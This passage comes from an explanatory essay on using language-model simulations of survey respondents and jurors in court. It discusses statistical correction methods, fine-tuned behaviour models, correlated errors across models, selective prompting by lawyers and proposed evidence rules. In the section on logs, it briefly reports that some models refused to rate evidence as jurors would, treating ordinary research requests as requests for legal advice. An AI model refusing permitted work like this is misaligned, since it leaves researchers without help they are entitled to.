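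This correlation measures something different from the more impressive ones in studies of simulated participants. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 with the results of American survey experiments compared effects across many experiments, whereas PPI depends on how well the model predicts which people will blame the shopkeeper. A model that correctly predicted that half the public would blame him, but nothing about who, would not reduce the number of respondents needed. Unfortunately, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models reproduce a group's overall spread of answers much more easily than they predict individuals' answers.

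### What mixed samples have gained so far

The gains in practice have been small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes the mixed subjects design of David Broska and others, which uses PPI to plan how many human and simulated participants to use within a given budget. They added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Another team used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

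In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tried the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, one about opinions and one about health. The best language models increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.8% for opinions and 2.6% for health. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys did better, at 7.5% and 12.2%.

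Language models have an advantage on new questions, such as the wet-floor question, because a conventional model needs earlier answers to learn from. When Wei and Zhu asked GPT-5-mini to predict how healthy people considered themselves, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's actual answers. A conventional model needed about 1,000 human answers to do as well. With a correlation of 0.44, a survey would need about a fifth fewer respondents, but the reduction may be smaller for most opinions, which are less closely tied to people's age and income than their health is.

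Zhu and colleagues found almost no gain from adding a model's answers in their foreign-policy experiments. Using a quarter of the human participants alone, they estimated the effects with an average error of 0.086. Adding the model's answers with a weight estimated from the data reduced the error to 0.085, and adding them at full weight increased it to 0.100. The estimated weights were typically only 0.11 or 0.12.

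PPI also assumes that the survey and the file represent the same population, and it does not correct a survey that reaches the wrong people. This matters in court because most litigation surveys use nonrandom online panels. Zhu and colleagues deliberately drew human samples that overrepresented certain kinds of people, to test whether the model could compensate. Adding the model's answers brought the estimate closer to the full human result in 41% of 120,000 trials, but on average the skewed samples were more accurate without them. *Synthetic social data* (2025) similarly found that even small or demographically skewed groups of people estimated the population's answers to the World Values Survey more reliably than six language models used without any human data.

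Other designs relax some of PPI's assumptions. Design-based supervised learning lets a researcher give some people a higher chance of selection than others, for example to include enough teenagers, as long as the researcher knows each person's chance. In another approach, the researcher estimates how the model's error varies with people's traits and subtracts the predicted error from each of the model's answers. This works only if the researcher has estimated the pattern correctly. All of these methods need human answers, and the correction becomes unreliable when there are very few.

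### Training a model on people's answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples of the task, instead of correcting its answers afterwards. Harrington and Stillwell fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on their mock-juror data on George's confession. They used about 1,200 people's ratings and paired each question with the average or most common human answer. They report that the model's answers to several core questions became statistically consistent with people's, and that its error for some demographic groups fell from 40% to less than 10%.

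These results show only that the model learned its training data. They don't show whether it can simulate jurors, because Harrington and Stillwell had not yet set aside any participants to test it on, and all the ratings concerned four versions of one confession. Harrington and Stillwell plan to collect more than 5,000 responses to the same four versions and hold some back for testing. That would test the model on new people, but a lawyer would want to know how it handles a new case. Training it on three versions and testing it on the fourth would give some idea of that. Training on average answers also teaches a model to ignore disagreement, which is already a weakness of simulated jurors.

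Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, tested how far such training carries over. They assembled 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 American experiments and fine-tuned models on some of the data. The table shows results for one small model, Llama 3 8B. Each figure is the average distance the model's answers would have to move to match people's, as a share of the response scale, so lower is better.

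| What was new in the test | Before training | After training | Assuming all answers equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of a familiar experiment | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 |
| Questions in a familiar experiment | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 |
| Whole experiments | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 |

Before training, the model's predictions were worse than a guess that every answer was equally popular. Training reduced its error by 71% for new versions of familiar experiments, 49% for new questions and 30% for new experiments. A model trained on people's views of wet floors might therefore do well when the time changes from ten minutes to twenty, but less well on a different kind of accident. Training also made the model slightly worse at predicting individuals' answers in the new experiments, so a model that better matches the spread of public opinion is not necessarily more useful for PPI.

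Larger projects have trained models on many kinds of behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) credits Centaur with starting this line of work. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did, and it also worked on new tasks.

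The strongest recent results come from Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 social science experiments, then tested it on 15 other experiments. Chiron predicted the direction of effects correctly 90.5% of the time, while the four other models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 79% to 83%. Its average error in the size of effects was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the three leading general models.

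Much of that gap arises because the models' answers vary less than people's. If people's averages are 4 and 5 and their standard deviation is 2, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations. A model with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.5 would show an effect of 2 standard deviations. Chiron's answers vary more realistically, so it exaggerates effects less often. It also showed no significant effect in 14 comparisons where people showed none, while the other models did so in only 2 to 5. But it missed about ten more of the effects that people did show than the other models did.

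Chiron is good evidence that training on human data can improve predictions for new experiments. But its test experiments came from psychology and management journals, and Ye and colleagues built Chiron on a model whose training data may have included descriptions of them. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way can predict what people consider reasonable in a new legal dispute.

### Several models, few independent opinions

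A lawyer without survey data might put the question to several models and average their answers. If the models' errors were independent, nine models would be worth nine opinions. When the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent opinions from k models is:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models that classified the same items, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

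*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an even higher average error correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, averaging the three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. If each model were typically 10 points off, their average would still be about 9 points off.

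Choosing better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

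Researchers could use an answer key to find the best model for legal knowledge afterwards, but they would need human answers to find the best one for lay judgment. The best model for one legal question may also not be the best for the next. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. A lawyer who gets an estimate of 40% from one model and 70% from another has a good reason to pay for a survey.

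### Uses that need less validation

A model can still be useful before a survey, when people's answers will later expose its mistakes. Researchers can use one to look for ambiguous wording, faulty attention checks or questions in the wrong order. Arbel suggests that regulators could try out consumer disclosures on models, and people who can't afford a mock jury could use them to get rough feedback on their case.

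Such a test is more trustworthy when the model fails it. If a model misinterprets a fee disclosure, the wording probably needs work. Even a perfect interpretation is weak evidence that shoppers will understand the disclosure, because models draw on more information than most shoppers have and process every word.

Models can also help researchers decide which ideas to test on people, as Zhu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues recommend, but using them to screen for statistically significant effects could be worthless. In the study of 156 experiments, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in models' answers. Suppose a regulator tries 100 changes to a label, and 10 of them affect shoppers. A model that detected 81% of the real effects and wrongly reported effects for 83% of the other changes would flag about 8 useful changes and 75 useless ones, which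 is no better than choosing at random.

Researchers would do better to rank the changes by the size of their predicted effect and test only the top few on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cautions that these rankings are less precise than they look, particularly when the real effects are small. It suggests publishing the simulated predictions alongside the human results, so that others can learn how often the rankings are right.

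## What a court may do with a model's answer

A court that consults a model about a disputed case usually has no human answers to compare with the model's answer, so it has to rely on rules for using that answer.

Arbel proposes that judges use a model as "a dictionary for reasonableness", to check their own intuitions before they rule. The judge would still decide the case. Litigants would have a right to know which model the judge used and how the judge prompted it, including any personas. They could also challenge the wording of the prompt and propose their own.

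Arbel also calls a model's answer "closer to a sophisticated survey than definitive proof", which suggests a different procedure. A judge can open a dictionary in chambers without telling anyone, but a survey normally comes with an expert whom the other side can question. The survey is the better comparison because a chatbot writes its answer to one person's question, whereas a dictionary exists before the dispute and reads the same for both sides. The chatbot's developer may also have withdrawn it by the time of an appeal.

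### Descriptive, normative and hybrid standards

Arbel thinks models are most useful, and raise the fewest concerns about legitimacy, when a legal test is descriptive. Two of the advertising cases Arbel cites show where they might help. In 2019 a federal court in New York considered a yogurt maker's claim of "33% less sugar" and found a rival's consumer survey persuasive. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case about batteries advertised as lasting "up to 50% longer" because it thought reasonable consumers would not take the phrase as a promise of typical performance.

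A model might have added more in the battery case, which ended before the parties had to present evidence. But at that stage a federal judge generally considers only the complaint, so the plaintiff would have had to include the model's results in it. Shana Becerra's complaint about Diet Dr Pepper described a survey of real consumers, and the court still dismissed her case.

The question put to the model also has to match the legal test. Arbel asked GPT-4.5 whether a buyer would consider the label "made in the USA" accurate or misleading on a bicycle assembled in California with a Chinese frame and American wheels and gears. The model answered "Misleading, high confidence." The Federal Trade Commission can't learn from one confident answer what share of buyers the label misleads.

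When a standard is normative, Arbel would use models only to show that a judge is making a choice. Suppose a court rules that no reasonable person would find a police search coercive, but simulated members of the community do. Arbel suggests that the court acknowledge it is making a value judgment, not describing how people react. That would be more honest, unless the model is wrong about the community and the court is admitting to a disagreement with the public that doesn't exist.

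Arbel classes negligence, consent and contract interpretation as hybrid standards, for which the model would supply the descriptive part and the judge the normative part. In a negligence case, for example, a judge could learn from the model that people care whether other shops put out warning signs, and then decide whether the whole trade is too careless. The judge would also need to explain how much weight they gave public opinion, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the model's answer had affected the result.

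### A party's expert

A party that wants an American federal court to consider evidence from simulated participants would ordinarily call an expert, such as a survey researcher. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party must show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that this rule already requires experts to show that any AI tools they use are reliable.

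Whether expert testimony based on simulated participants would be admissible depends on what the expert claims. Arbel's experiments give some support to testimony that people would judge a shopkeeper more harshly if most shops used warning signs, but almost none to testimony that 62% of people would blame the shopkeeper.

The other side can question an expert in front of the jury about the model. *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (CBS News) describes how an expert's use of ChatGPT to help create his report hurt his side in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judge's instruction follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body. Disclosure matters even more when a model supplies an expert's data as well as helping with the writing.

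### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A shopkeeper could similarly offer a printout in which a chatbot predicts that most people would not blame him.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would fill this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft. The draft covers any product of artificial intelligence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements and give the other side reasonable notice. Ordinarily, the party would also need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though "in exceptional circumstances"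 a court could accept other proof. The version the committee published for comment in 2025 applied to "machine-generated" evidence, a term most commenters thought too broad.

The draft comes with a note on what judges should consider. The table applies its main points to a model's answer about lay judgment.

| Question for the judge | Likely answer for a general chatbot |
|---|---|
| Do the training data represent the population in the case? | Hard to establish, because developers rarely publish them |
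| Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? | Rarely, for legal questions about reasonableness |
| Can someone reproduce or audit the output? | Only with full records and the same version |
| Have independent evaluators and the opponent had access? | Usually to the model's answers, but not to its training |
| Does the opponent know how and why the process works? | In general terms only |

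Under the note, a court should usually exclude output that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it has a low error rate. A party could estimate the error rate by surveying people on similar questions, but that would remove much of the saving from using a model.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 will not take effect soon, if it ever does. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. A revised version would need another round of comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed the rule.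 More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law professor Andrea Roth replied in a letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this." Bellin looks to the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court, for a solution. Furman's committee doubts that this rule applies, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

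### An expert the court appoints

Arbel suggests Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which lets a judge appoint an expert after hearing from the parties, as a framework for judges who want to use a model openly. The expert must tell both sides the findings, and either side may question the expert under oath and call its own experts. A model cannot testify under oath, so the expert would be a person who ran the model and could explain every choice made in running it.

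A court-appointed expert has no reason to look for a favourable answer, but still has to choose a model, a temperature and a wording. Cummins found that such choices could move a simulated correlation from clearly negative to strongly positive. The expert could therefore be badly wrong by accident, and jurors might trust the answer more because the court chose the expert.

Cost is another obstacle. In most civil cases the parties pay a court-appointed expert, in shares the judge sets. That might be acceptable in a dispute between two yogurt companies, but a few hours of an expert's time could cost more than a tenant's whole claim. Judges have seldom used the rule even for conventional experts.

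### A judge's private question

Judge Newsom questioned chatbots himself and printed their answers. Rules 702 and 706 did not govern this, and Rule 707 would not have either, because it covers evidence that a party offers.

Most American states have adopted a version of a model code that forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case independently, including online. Judges may research the law, however, and the meaning of a statute is a question of law. Newsom's questions about the words in an insurance policy and a sentencing guideline were therefore easier to defend than Judge Deahl's question about whether a dog in a hot car was in danger, which was close to the fact the prosecution had to prove. Asking a chatbot whether shoppers would misunderstand a label is also closer to investigating a fact.

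A judge can accept some facts without evidence, which is called judicial notice. In federal court, such a fact must be generally known in the area or come from a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. A chatbot's estimate of public opinion meets neither condition.

Official guidance on judges' use of AI is mostly general. In July 2025 the administrative office of the US federal courts circulated interim guidance that warned judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It advised them to check AI output and to consider whether to disclose their use of it. Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue but do not generally have to describe the research behind a judgment. Arbel's proposal would require more disclosure, since the parties could see the judge's prompt.

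On November 24, 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee to develop safeguards and ethical standards for AI in its courts.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not included. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and allow human oversight. The Act's introductory text states that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision.

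The EU's AI Act would probably classify a product as high-risk if it is sold to courts for estimating what consumers think. A general chatbot that a judge consults once is harder to classify, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. A simulation that an expert runs for one party seems to fall outside the category, since the expert is not acting for the court. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

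### Choosing the favourable answer

A party that discloses one model and one prompt does not reveal the others it tried and discarded. This selective prompting can produce a misleading result even if every setting is defensible and every answer is genuine.

Suppose 40% of the public would blame the shopkeeper who left a floor wet for ten minutes. The customer's lawyer wants a simulation in which a majority blames him. Each combination of model, wording and personas gives an estimate that is right on average, but with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between combinations. A single combination has a 16% chance of showing a majority against the shopkeeper. If the lawyer tries k combinations with independent errors, the chance that at least one shows a majority is:

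1 − (1 − 0.16)^k

| Combinations tried | Chance of at least one majority | Average of the highest result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 5 | 58% | 52% |
| 10 | 82% | 55% |
| 20 | 97% | 59% |

After twenty attempts, the lawyer will almost certainly have a simulated majority to show the court. The shopkeeper's lawyer could do the same and report that only 21% of people blame him. Each could also run the chosen combination thousands of times and report a tiny margin of error.

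The search would be cheap. At the prices Arbel quotes for OpenAI's o1, an earlier model, 1,000 sessions with a 500-word story and a 50-word answer would cost about $10.50, and all twenty combinations about $210. Commissioning twenty random surveys of 400 people would cost far more and would hardly ever work. Even with twenty attempts, the chance that one of them showed a majority against the shopkeeper would be about one in 2,000. (A lawyer could still distort a survey by choosing a slanted question.)

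The robbery confession in Harrington and Stillwell's study shows how the choice of model alone could help one side. A prosecutor who wanted the jury to hear the edited version, which called the second defendant, William, "the other person", could present Claude's low ratings as proof that the editing protected William. Gemini tended to overrate the evidence, so its ratings would be more useful to William's lawyer.

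### Remedies for selective prompting

The parties could fix the model, the prompt and the number of sessions before anyone runs the simulation. This works for researchers who register their plans in good faith, but a lawyer could try twenty combinations first and then register the one that most favors the client. It would be safer for each side to propose several wordings, for the court to use them all or choose among them at random, and for the expert to report every result. Averaging twenty combinations like those in the example would reduce the typical error from 10 points to about 2, though the improvement would be smaller with real models because they share many of their errors.

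Full logs would let the other side see each prompt, setting and answer, including failed runs. That would help them catch a careless expert, but the logs would omit anything run on another account. American procedure makes such runs easier to hide, because a party can normally obtain the facts and data that a testifying expert considered, but not the work of a consultant who will never testify. A lawyer could have a consultant try many prompts and give the witness only the one that produced the most helpful answer.

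Logs also omit instructions the lawyer never saw. Harrington and Stillwell suspect that hidden prompts and content filters distorted some of their results, and some models refused to rate evidence as a juror would, treating the request as one for legal advice. Running a model through a developer's programming interface avoids some of the instructions built into a chat product, but not the effects of the model's training.

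Tests by the opponent are harder to evade, because the opponent doesn't need to know what the first lawyer discarded. The shopkeeper's expert can change the wording, the personas or the model and see whether the majority disappears. If it does, the answer depends on the settings, and the judge can give it little weight. The opponent needs access to the same version of the model and the skill to use it, so a court should refuse results from a version that has been withdrawn or that only one side can run.

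None of these remedies corrects an error that all the combinations share. If they all tend to be too harsh on shopkeepers, for example, the opponent's tests would only confirm the wrong figure.

### Objections that a better model would answer

Some objections to using models in court depend on mistakes that current models make. One is that models tend to understate disagreement among ordinary people, which could lead a judge to end a case that should go to a jury.

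Until models represent disagreement better, courts could refuse to treat simulated agreement as a reason to end a case. A judge who was about to end one could still treat simulated disagreement as a reason to think again and perhaps send the case to a jury. This rule would protect the right to a jury but lead to some unnecessary trials, and parties would still have an incentive to search for prompts that produced disagreement.

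Models can also misrepresent minorities. They make members of a group sound too alike, and Arbel concedes that simulations are less reliable for more specific groups. Arbel therefore sees a stronger case for consulting real people when a decision would deeply affect a minority. A model that reproduced the range of views within each group would answer this part of the objection.

Arbel's case for helping poorer litigants also depends partly on how accurate the model's answers are. A landlord might tell a tenant to pay for repairs because the damage goes beyond normal wear and tear. The tenant could describe the damage to a panel of simulated people and learn whether they agree. Previously, only wealthy parties could afford to ask a mock jury such a question. But if the answer is wrong, the tenant may pay money they don't owe, or reject a fair settlement and lose in court. Arbel worries that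 inexperienced users will trust such answers too much and that companies will sell them as jury predictions, and suggests court rules or professional standards for their use.

### Objections that would remain

Even a perfectly accurate model would not make litigants equal. Suppose 40% of people would side with the landlord, the landlord's lawyer can try 100 combinations of settings, and the tenant's can try only 5. If the other figures match the earlier example, the result most favorable to the landlord will show 65% support for the landlord on average, and the one most favorable to the tenant will show 28%. A judge who split the difference would get 47%, which is 7 points too high. Better models would narrow this gap by making the settings matter less, but the landlord could still better afford an expert to explain the results.

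Safeguards for evidence could make that inequality worse. The draft of Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert, so the tenant could run a cheap simulation at home but might not be able to afford the expert needed to present it in court. Small-claims courts often apply evidence rules loosely, which would help the tenant present the result but would also let in poor simulations. Cheap simulation is therefore easiest to justify as private advice, for example on whether to bring a claim, as long as the tenant knows how wrong it might be.

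Even an accurate simulation would not fully satisfy the right to a jury. The US Constitution guarantees juries for serious crimes and many civil claims, whether or not jurors are the best available measure of public opinion. Jurors still decide the case if an expert tells them about a simulation, but not if a judge replaces their verdict with a simulated one, even one that matches what most juries would have said.

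A defender of models can reply that judges already end cases by predicting what reasonable jurors would think, usually with no data. Harrington and Stillwell cite Suja Thomas's *Why Summary Judgment Is Unconstitutional* (2007), but American courts have not accepted the claim in its title. If the practice is lawful, using better information should not make it less so. However, this reply only justifies using a model to inform a decision that a judge already has the power to make.

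Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror who decides what counts as careless driving may one day face a similar jury over their own driving. A model will never be in that position, so on this view it lacks something a legitimate judge needs, however good its decisions are.

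One objection is that judges and the people they judge seldom trade places in practice. A federal judge is unlikely to face eviction or a debt collector. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the same law still applies to the judge, and that jurors fit their ideal better anyway. Their argument is a strong reason not to let a model decide cases, but a much weaker reason not to let a person consult one. It would become a strong reason against consulting too if judges routinely adopted the model's answer, because the decision would no longer be made by someone who could also be judged.

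Accurate measurement also does not settle what a court owes to the minority. Even a perfect model could not show that the people who thought the ramming in *Scott v. Harris* unjustified were unreasonable. Kahan and colleagues use the term "cognitive illiberalism" for dismissing such people without noticing the influence of one's own values. Arbel hopes that models will help judges notice such disagreement, and they could if judges looked at the whole range of answers. But a judge who looked only for the majority view could use the same figures to dismiss the minority with more confidence.
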